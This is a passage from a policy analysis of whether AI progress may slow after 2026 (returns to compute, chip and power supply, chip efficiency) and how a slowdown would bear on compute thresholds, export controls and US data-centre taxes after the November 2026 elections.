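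METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing employees. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's headline estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

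METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up in AI progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. It saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would block progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident about them.

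### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can use extra compute for pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, or for reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers to problems. They can also use it for inference, by letting the model reason longer on each query.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so in 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that more pre-training was no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI was getting more improvement from each extra dollar spent on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and couldn't yet expand that stage to the size of GPT-4.5's training run. This shows that post-training was the better investment at the time, but not that the returns to pre-training had fallen.

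Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, suggests that pre-training still works. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that larger or better pre-training drove much of the model's jump in capability, and that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts. If the figure is right, an ordinary increase in compute came with an unusually large gain in capability, but the figure is a guess based on Anthropic's total supply of chips.

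The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much of it to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, and the cost of inference recurs with every use. Epoch AI replied that much of this is right but overstated, partly because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Developers have kept improving their models in 2026, but this doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because the improvements may have taken a great deal of compute.

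The cleanest test of returns to compute is to compare models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within two openly available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by about the same factor. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for Meta having trained every size of Llama on the same text. This is modest evidence for steady returns, because the gains levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute and most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. It is also not direct evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

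### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made a careful case that diminishing returns would let cheap models catch up with expensive ones. They used a scaling law of the usual form, with these constants:

error = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

With these values, ten times the training compute (C) cuts the removable error by 30 percent.

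They then compared a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57 times a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). Putting their numbers into the formula gives these gaps in error:

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Budget of the growing developer | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
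| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |

After ten years, the richer developer spends about 340,000 times as much but has less than half its peak advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they converted the errors into benchmark scores. Cheap models trained by someone else catch up even faster, because the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen so quickly. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years.

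Their own data gave the argument mixed support. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models overall, as predicted. But the gap between models with few parameters and the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

The acceleration since then doesn't show whether cheap models are catching up, because they could be speeding up too. But it does count against using Gundlach and colleagues' formula to predict a slowdown at the frontier. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and the researchers wrote that they were unsure whether it applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning or from synthetic data. Developers have moved toward these methods. A small difference in error may also matter a lot on a long task, where a single mistake can ruin the result. In the researchers' calculation for tasks with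 several steps, the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings have led forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

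One group of forecasters estimates that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Their most aggressive earlier model gave this speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. Simple extrapolations put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

These methods are less independent than they look, since most rely on data from Anthropic and some use employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. The forecasters say they wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The two forecasts differ on how soon such a researcher will arrive, and neither factors in a slowdown in returns.

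### Money, chips and training time

An input slowdown is easier to imagine, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, faster than the world's supply of AI compute. That supply has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training can't outgrow supply indefinitely, since it would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

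So far training compute has grown about 5 times a year, faster than the total supply of computing power, mostly because developers have trained for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, so the computing power they use at any moment has grown only about 3.6 times a year, close to the growth in total supply. But a run longer than about nine months is probably a bad investment, since better chips and algorithms arrive before it finishes. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. Unless they then add chips faster, training compute would grow only about 3.6 times a year.

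Supply is likely to grow more slowly too. If sales of new computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, growth in the total stock will slow towards that rate. A few developers could still grow faster by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. A developer that started at 12 percent and grew 3.6-fold a year, while the world grew 2.5-fold, would need half of all AI compute after four years, which at most one or two companies could have.

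Money for compute isn't scarce yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent a combined $230 billion on capital expenditure in the same quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

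The forecast of $1.3 trillion is only about 40 percent above the third quarter's pace of $920 billion a year. If each dollar also bought 49 percent more performance, as it has each year since 2023, these companies would add about twice as much compute as before, rather than two and a half times as much.

Capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now exceeds the cash they earn from operations, so they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at this pace. This makes them more exposed to changes in investor confidence, and shares tied to AI fell in the autumn of 2026. A fund that invests in AI cloud companies had lost more than 43 percent since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A broader data-centre fund was up by more than 9 percent, so investors seem to have turned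 against the smaller and riskier companies in particular. According to Understanding AI, the case for a bubble is weaker than a year ago, because AI revenue has grown even faster than investment.

A fall in share prices takes a long time to reduce compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies are now finishing sites they started in 2024. If they cancelled new projects today, much of the effect would appear at the end of 2028.

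### Power and parts

Power supply hasn't stopped the AI industry from growing quickly. The International Energy Agency tracked 93 data centres built specifically for AI, and their estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable.

The same figures suggest that growth will slow. The 93 sites will have about 50 gigawatts of capacity when finished. Since large sites take about two years to build, most of those that will open by the end of 2028 should already be under construction. If all 50 gigawatts are ready by then, capacity will have grown about 1.6 times a year. If chips also do 34 percent more work per watt each year, compute will have grown about 2.2 times a year. This rough calculation leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres, sites the agency missed and projects that move unusually fast, all of which could raise the estimate.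 Delays would lower it.

Delays are likely. The agency says shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment will persist in the coming years, and it has lowered its forecast of data centres' electricity use because of them. AI chips sit idle if memory doesn't supply data fast enough. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can supply, and the agency expects companies won't build them all.

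The agency may be underestimating investment. It expects another $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, or $800 billion a year over five years. The five American companies alone are currently spending at a higher rate than that on capital projects, though some of their spending isn't related to data centres.

The biggest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That is about 160 times the raw computing power, or growth of 3.55 times a year. The post forecasts that such growth will slow after 2028. If spending stopped rising, compute purchases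 would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5 times a year.

Most of the evidence for an input slowdown concerns 2027 and 2028. The only slowdown already visible in the data is the fall in the growth of chip sales since 2023, which followed an exceptional surge.

### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

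future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Growth rates here are measured in doublings. If the compute a developer uses for research and training grew 2.2 times a year instead of 5, it would double about 1.1 times a year instead of 2.3, so time horizons would grow half as fast. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes 21 months. At half the speed, it would take 42 months.

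Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own 2025 projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a different model, in which the pace of progress depends on how much compute researchers have and not on how fast it is growing:

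pace = productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The model assumes the world's compute doubles every six months, so if research kept a fixed share of it, the pace would double every year even if productivity stayed the same. If compute doubled only once a year, the pace would still rise by 41 percent a year. Productivity also rises with capability, increasing tenfold by the time AI outperforms top human experts.

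The two models disagree most about what happens if compute stops growing. Progress gradually fades in the first model but continues, and can even speed up, in the second. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI without more chips, because it treats compute, not labour, as the limit on research.

The evidence from 2026 fits the second model better. Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which should not happen if progress only keeps pace with compute. But this is one company over one year, most of the evidence is not public, and AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Slower growth in inputs would probably still delay progress, though by less than the 2025 forecast implied.

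### Chip efficiency

Growth in the performance per dollar of AI chips shows no slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Performance per watt has improved more slowly. At its rated speed and power, a Blackwell chip does about 2.1 trillion operations a second per watt, 47 percent more than an H100. That is about 21 percent a year over the two years between the chips, well below the 34 percent a year that the largest AI machines averaged between 2019 and 2025. Much of Blackwell's extra speed comes from using more silicon and more power.

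But the comparison uses peak speed, which increasingly understates what chips can do for AI agents. On Epoch AI's inference index, Nvidia's newest Blackwell system, the GB300, has eight times the per-chip capacity of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Even if each GB300 chip draws twice the power of an H200, it does four times as much work per watt.

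This probably overstates the gain somewhat, since the GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput in a test with a real model. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from the next generation, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which would have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Any increase in power per chip would reduce the gain per watt.

*The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that power supply, rather than silicon, now limits how quickly companies can add AI compute. The name plays on Moore's law, the old trend of putting ever more transistors on a chip. Under "Watt's law", AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which CSIS would measure in tokens per joule. Efficiency gains would come from memory, networks, software and keeping chips busy, as well as from better transistors.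 CSIS notes that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has warned investors that energy use could put a ceiling on training.

CSIS is right to focus on the whole system, and the GB300 is a good example, but CSIS overstates the role of power. The International Energy Agency lists memory and packaging as bottlenecks alongside power equipment, and a company with plenty of electricity still needs chips. Power looks like the tightest limit in particular places, such as Northern Virginia, more than for the industry as a whole.

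### What would show each slowdown in 2027

The thresholds below are judgments, set far enough from current trends that a single odd quarter wouldn't cross them.

| Kind of slowdown | Observation in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Returns | The best score on the Epoch index rises by about 6 points or less over the year, while training compute still grows about fivefold |
| Input | Computing power of newly sold chips grows less than twofold over a year, or the largest training runs grow less than 3.6 times |
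| Chip efficiency | Performance per dollar and inference work per watt both rise by less than 20 percent a year once Vera Rubin chips are in wide use |

The test for returns needs data on compute as well as capability, because a weaker score could mean that developers had fewer chips. It also needs data on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in its released models and becomes clear only when its internal models are included. If developers hold back more of their best systems in 2027, progress will look slower to outsiders than it is.

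Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In an estimate published two months later, METR found no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by October. If developers agreed to hold back, capability scores and training compute might both flatten while chips, money and power remained plentiful. Chip sales would help distinguish this from a shortage, since companies would probably keep buying hardware to serve their customers.

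## How a slowdown would change the case for each policy

According to one argument, a slowdown in AI scaling in 2027 or 2028 would move policy towards taxing computing and controlling chips, for several reasons. While each new model can do startling things, legislators worry about dangers nobody has seen yet, such as help with biological weapons, and write rules about testing. Once new models are only slightly better than old ones, those worries fade, but data centres still bring noise, power lines and higher electricity bills. AI companies with equally good models have to compete on price, so the cost of chips and power matters more to them. If chips, power or building permits are scarce, whoever already has them earns unusually high profits, which a government can tax without discouraging much economic activity. Legislators also have more time to write taxes because the industry is changing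 more slowly.

Each step is plausible, but the steps don't all follow from the same slowdown. Worries about unknown dangers fade if returns to scaling slow, but unusually high profits come from a shortage of inputs, and models could keep improving quickly during a shortage. Extra time would also let testers finish studying one generation of models before the next arrived, which would help rules on models even though the case for those rules is supposed to weaken.

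| Policy | Returns slowdown | Input slowdown | Chip-efficiency slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on receipts or tokens | Weaker case: lower profits, fewer lost jobs | Stronger while the shortage lasts | Little change |
| Electricity excise | Weaker if companies build less | Stronger if power is short, weaker if chips are | Stronger: the same computing needs more power |
| Export controls on chips | Mixed: they matter less for training but still matter for inference | Stronger: each chip is harder to replace | Stronger at first, weaker as rivals catch up |
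| Training-compute thresholds | Weaker: compute is a worse guide to capability | Little change | Slightly stronger: the numbers go out of date more slowly |
| Tests and incident reports | Easier to write, but less urgent | Little change | Little change |

### If returns slow: compute thresholds

Laws that use training compute to pick out dangerous models work only while more training compute reliably makes a model more capable.

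*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators liked this arrangement. Very large training runs are easy to spot, and scaling laws roughly predict how capable the model will be. Only a few rich companies can afford such runs, so the rules don't affect anyone else. But this reasoning assumes that pre-training will remain the main source of progress, which Caputo doubted, partly because good text is running out. One estimate put the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens, about twenty times what leading models were then using. Caputo thinks US export controls on chips rest on the same assumption.

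If pre-training stopped paying, developers would look for gains by letting a model work longer on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. If a user uses 10,000 times the normal amount of computing on a question, inference rises by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If each of these is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is well above both thresholds.

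The user pays for the extra computing with every answer. If an ordinary answer costs 0.3 cents, one using 10,000 times the computing costs $30. No company would give such answers away to millions of people, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer could easily afford one. The main limit is that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of extra computing. Developers are raising that limit, and OpenAI has already shown that its o3 model can make use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

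Ord suggests keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would catch more of the models the policy is meant to cover. But regulators would have to decide which kinds of training count, and a FLOP count was attractive because it left them little to decide.

Ord and Caputo were preparing for a slowdown at a time when the largest developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs. The slowdown didn't arrive. Developers kept increasing training compute, and pre-training still seems worthwhile. Long reasoning spread anyway, so training-compute thresholds became a worse guide to capability while progress was speeding up. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system pre-trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, although its training was technically below that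 threshold. If returns to training slowed, the problem would get worse, because developers would put even more of their new chips into inference.

### Rules for the moment of use

If a model's abilities depend on how much computing it uses to answer a question, regulators need rules that apply when people use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the review of chip-based controls, rates 20 ways to regulate use. They include counting tokens, checking customers' identities, filtering answers and limiting what an AI agent may do without permission. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially.

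That is less encouraging than it sounds, because the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have modest skills. Ansari found no adequate method against a government running models on its own behalf, and only three that would partly work. Retraining a model can remove many of its restrictions, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop has no provider to check anything.

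Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring queries than to monitoring training, because queries reveal what individual people are asking, while the number of chips used in a training run reveals information about a company. Ansari compares monitoring queries to surveillance of communications. Some of this already happens. Google's cloud service keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, regardless of the developer's own policy.

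Ansari found a counterpart among the hardware controls for 12 of the 20 methods. In nine of these pairs, the two methods do much the same job at different times. For example, a provider's token counts and a cloud company's billing records both measure how much computing a customer used. In the other three pairs, the inference rule depends on the hardware. A law requiring a model to run only in certain countries can't work unless someone can establish where the chips are. A move from training to inference would therefore make location checks on chips more useful.

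The effect on export controls is harder to judge. Ord points out that a stolen or downloaded model is worth less when its user must pay for enormous amounts of inference, so a government that controls chips would still control much of the capability. But companies can spread inference across many sites far more easily than training. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres in Europe, for a total of 7,000 chips. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, below the 12 million limit in the November rule on remote access. Chips scattered like this are little use for a large training run, but they can answer questions well because each site can run its own copy of the model. The bureau might argue that the sites are linked, but each operator may not know about the other nine.

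### If returns slow: revenue and relief

A slowdown in returns to scaling would also weaken the case for taxing AI to replace lost wage taxes. If models stop improving much, they will replace fewer workers, and the government will lose less revenue. Unlike a tax on receipts, Representative Casar's token tax would adjust automatically because its rate is tied to unemployment.

AI companies' profits would probably fall too, since slow progress in the most advanced models gives cheaper ones time to catch up. Suppose a 100-megawatt site earns about $2.4 billion a year and costs $1.1 billion a year for equipment, buildings and power. If the price of computing halved, some of the site's taxes would change much more than others.

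| 100-megawatt site, per year | Price of computing today | Half that price |
|---|---|---|
| Left after costs, before tax | $1.3 billion | $100 million |
| 21 percent tax on that profit | $273 million | $21 million |
| 3 percent tax on receipts | $72 million | $36 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |

Revenue from the taxes on electricity and receipts would hold up best, which is what a treasury wants. But the receipts tax would rise from 6 percent of the site's profit to 36 percent, and if the price fell slightly further, the operator would owe the tax while making a loss. The complaint critics now make about a few expensive locations would then apply to much of the industry.

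Companies in financial trouble ask for help. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is already urging the federal government to make clear that it won't tolerate a bailout. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper's case for ending data centres' tax breaks also depends on the boom. In it, Wyden's staff called the breaks unnecessary because demand for new data centres is overwhelming and hyperscalers are spending "hand-over-fist". In a slump, companies would argue that weak demand makes the breaks necessary and ask for them back.

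### If chips, power or permits run short

The case for a compute tax is strongest in an input slowdown. Suppose an hour on a chip costs an operator $2, including a normal profit, and a shortage pushes the price to $3. After a tax of 30 cents an hour, the operator still earns 70 cents more than usual, so the chip stays in service and the price stays at $3 while the shortage lasts. Without a shortage, the price would be $2, and the tax would mean it had to rise over time to about $2.30 for anyone to keep building capacity.

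Local politics may already be producing this kind of shortage. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, early market commentary suggests that data centres with permits and power are becoming more valuable because new local limits make it harder for competitors to build. Existing owners may be able to charge higher rents. Local limits would create this gain, so there is a good argument for giving some of it to the public.

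But who earns the extra money depends on what is scarce. If permits or grid connections are scarce, the owners of finished sites earn it, and a tax on data-centre receipts would reach them. If chips are scarce, Nvidia and its suppliers can raise their prices and take most of it, and a receipts tax would then fall on data-centre operators making ordinary profits. The International Energy Agency forecasts both kinds of shortage, so the two could occur together.

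A power shortage would strengthen the case for an electricity tax, since each additional kilowatt-hour would cost other customers more. A chip shortage would weaken that case by limiting how much power the industry can use, but it would strengthen the case for export controls, because China would find it harder to replace the chips it couldn't buy and American companies would object more strongly to chip sales abroad.

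A compute shortage caused by local opposition can also make AI harder to monitor. The most common limit on the ballot in November was a cap on a site's power use, typically 25 megawatts. That is enough for at most 35,000 H100s, far too few for the largest training runs but plenty for serving customers. Such caps could push companies towards many medium-sized sites, and Ord warns that governments find dispersed computing harder to track.

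### If chips stop becoming more efficient

The case for taxing electricity would be stronger if chips stopped doing more work per watt. While efficiency rises 35 percent a year, a fixed charge per kilowatt-hour falls by about a quarter a year per operation. If efficiency stalled, the charge per operation would stay the same. A company that wanted twice the computing would need twice the power, so the tax would raise more money, and the damage to the grid and the climate would also grow.

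A slowdown would weaken the case for taxes on equipment. In March 2026, legislators in Washington state were advancing a bill to keep a sales tax break for new data centres but end it for existing ones that replace or upgrade their equipment (Fortune, 2026). When work per watt improves by 35 percent a year, a four-year-old chip does less than a third as much work per watt as a new one, so an operator short of power has good reason to replace it. If new chips were no better, operators would run the old ones until they failed, and the state would collect much less.

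Legal limits written in TPP would go out of date more slowly. But the chips China already has would also stay useful for longer, and its chipmakers could catch up more easily. If chip efficiency improves by 35 percent a year, a rival four years behind makes chips that are about 3.3 times less efficient. If American designs stalled and the rival kept improving at its old pace, the gap would close in four years, and there would be little left for export controls to withhold. Location checks or metering built into new chips would also take longer to spread, because owners would replace their older chips more slowly. Designers would probably respond with more specialised chips, which are harder to define in a law.

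### What moved governments in 2026

Governments have moved towards taxes and hardware rules without any of these slowdowns. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review. Akin reports that by mid-November, with more measures decided, Ballotpedia's count was 52 out of 53. Bans on new data centres passed with 77 percent of the vote in conservative Edgewater, Florida, and 84 percent in liberal Alhambra, California.

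Trish reports in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that the average margin was 49 points. The restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way and local leaders argued that limits would cost the town revenue. Opponents of data centers had probably already organised in the places that voted, so the results overstate how strongly the average town would support restrictions. A few measures were only loosely about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that the count includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

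National polls point the same way by smaller margins. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The issue was crucial to their vote for Congress for 23 percent and a major factor for another 33 percent. About two thirds of those who called it major or crucial were Democrats. Voters often give exit pollsters reasons for a choice they would have made anyway, and Trish advises caution in interpreting exit polls.

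Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which the Democratic share among people living within about a mile of a data centre rose from 54 to 61 percent between May and October, while the national share rose from 53 to 55. Few people live that close, so the sample was probably small.

Campaigns most often cited electricity bills to explain opposition to data centers. Akin reports that residential electricity prices have risen more than 10 percent since 2024, and that 89 percent of voters in the election called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. But in an August survey that asked 1,000 adults for reasons in their own words, only 10 percent mentioned utility costs, while 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life, and 13 percent distrust of AI. Most of these complaints are about the data centers' size,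 noise, and use of water and power, so they would remain if AI models stopped improving.

Fear of AI also plays a part, though it is harder to measure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good and that these voters oppose a local data centre, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs as well as rising energy prices. When Wyden introduced the October package, he said that Americans feel "the looming fear of AI job losses". This is mostly fear of what AI may soon do, and rapid progress increases it.

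In 2026, worries about AI's dangers and worries about its costs seem to have reinforced each other, rather than the first crowding out the second. Rules on model behaviour advanced alongside the taxes. House Democrats have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits of models before release.

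Budget gaps explain the state taxes better than AI does. Fortune reports that 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in Virginia's Senate voted to end the sales tax exemption for data centres. The House and Senate leaders couldn't agree, and by June the exemption was the main obstacle to passing a budget. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes one proposed compromise, a fee on the centres' diesel generators. The electricity tax came out of the same dispute. Minnesota had already ended its exemption for the electricity that the largest data centres buy and added a fee on their electricity use.

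The limits on renting chips abroad and the chip bills in the defence package came from the Nvidia scandal and the debate over rivalry with China. Few of the people who voted against data centres in November were thinking about chips overseas. Both parties support these hardware rules, which is why National Law Review lists export controls among the AI measures with the best chance of passing in the next Congress.

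The order of events in the claim may even be backwards. If local opposition to data centres keeps growing, policy could cause an input slowdown before any slowdown changes policy. Developers have cancelled more than $260 billion of planned data centres this year, according to a count by the climate news outlet Heatmap that Mother Jones cites. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would be about 5 gigawatts, compared with the 17 gigawatts of AI data centres that the International Energy Agency found operating in September. Some of the cancelled projects were probably speculative, and others will reappear elsewhere.

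### Data-centre taxes in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so a data-centre tax would need at least four Republicans. TechRadar reports that the November bill on grid costs, which had a Republican sponsor, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, got at least 60 votes.

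Tax bills can also pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve changes to spending, revenue or the debt limit with 51 votes (Ballotpedia, *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*). Democrats could lose five of their own senators and still pass a tax on data centres this way. Until January 2029, though, President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026), so Democrats would need to win over 11 Republican senators.

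Republicans have discussed a last reconciliation bill before they lose control, which could in theory create an opening for a compute tax. EY (2026) noted in August that a broad bill would let senators add tax amendments by simple majority. By late November such a bill looked increasingly unlikely, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026).

Mayer Brown also thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass by itself, and expects supporters to attach it to something Congress has to pass. The next highway programme needs more than $100 billion of new revenue, and the $29.9 billion from Senator Warner's depreciation bill would cover less than a third of that. Congress must also raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027, and the tax exemptions for tips and overtime, which Trump wants to keep, expire at the end of 2028.

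Ending tax breaks has the best chance of becoming law, because some Republicans want it too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri would exclude data centres from Opportunity Zones. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio would impose a federal tax equal to whatever a large AI data centre receives in state and local incentives. If Virginia gave a company $100 million in tax relief, the company would owe the federal government $100 million, so states would have no reason to outbid each other. A bipartisan group in the House has asked the Treasury to look into companies claiming the research credit for data-centre costs. Even the libertarian Cato Institute calls that credit a subsidy in *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, though it would repeal the credit for every company.

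Wyden's excise is harder to win support for. In August, NOTUS counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to data centres, including a moratorium on building them. Representative Ted Lieu, the likely chairman of a proposed House committee on AI, warns that blocking construction would push it abroad. Akin thinks Trump might accept a deal that combines faster building with higher taxes. That seems possible, but such a deal would more likely raise payments to towns than create a federal excise. The Associated Press reports that technology companies are already promising more money to communities that accept data centres.

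### What a slowdown would add

Most of these decisions will come before anyone knows whether AI has slowed. Congress will negotiate over highways and the debt limit in 2027, but the clearest reasons to expect slower growth in compute apply to 2028. A data centre tax passed in 2027 would therefore fall on an industry that is still booming.

An input slowdown after that would add the most to the shift. It would keep profits at existing sites high and probably keep household bills in the news. It would also give budget writers an easy tax target that can't quickly move. Because legislators help to create this kind of slowdown, they should be careful about calling the resulting profits an unforeseeable windfall.

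Slower gains in chip efficiency would have a smaller effect, mainly strengthening the case for taxing electricity rather than equipment. Voters are unlikely to notice the change, which would take several years to reach their bills.

A slowdown in returns to scaling would probably weaken the case for new taxes, because fears about jobs would ease and the industry would have less to tax. It wouldn't undo the local limits on data centres, since the people who voted for them mostly objected to the buildings. The larger effect would be on regulators, who would have to rely less on how much compute a model was trained with and more on what happens when people use it. Virginia may be the first government to have to decide on a tax in these conditions, because its electricity tax expires at the end of June 2028. If returns have slowed by then, data centre operators will be asking for relief while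 legislators look for a way to replace up to $600 million a year.

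## Whether the law can define AI chips as they become more specialised

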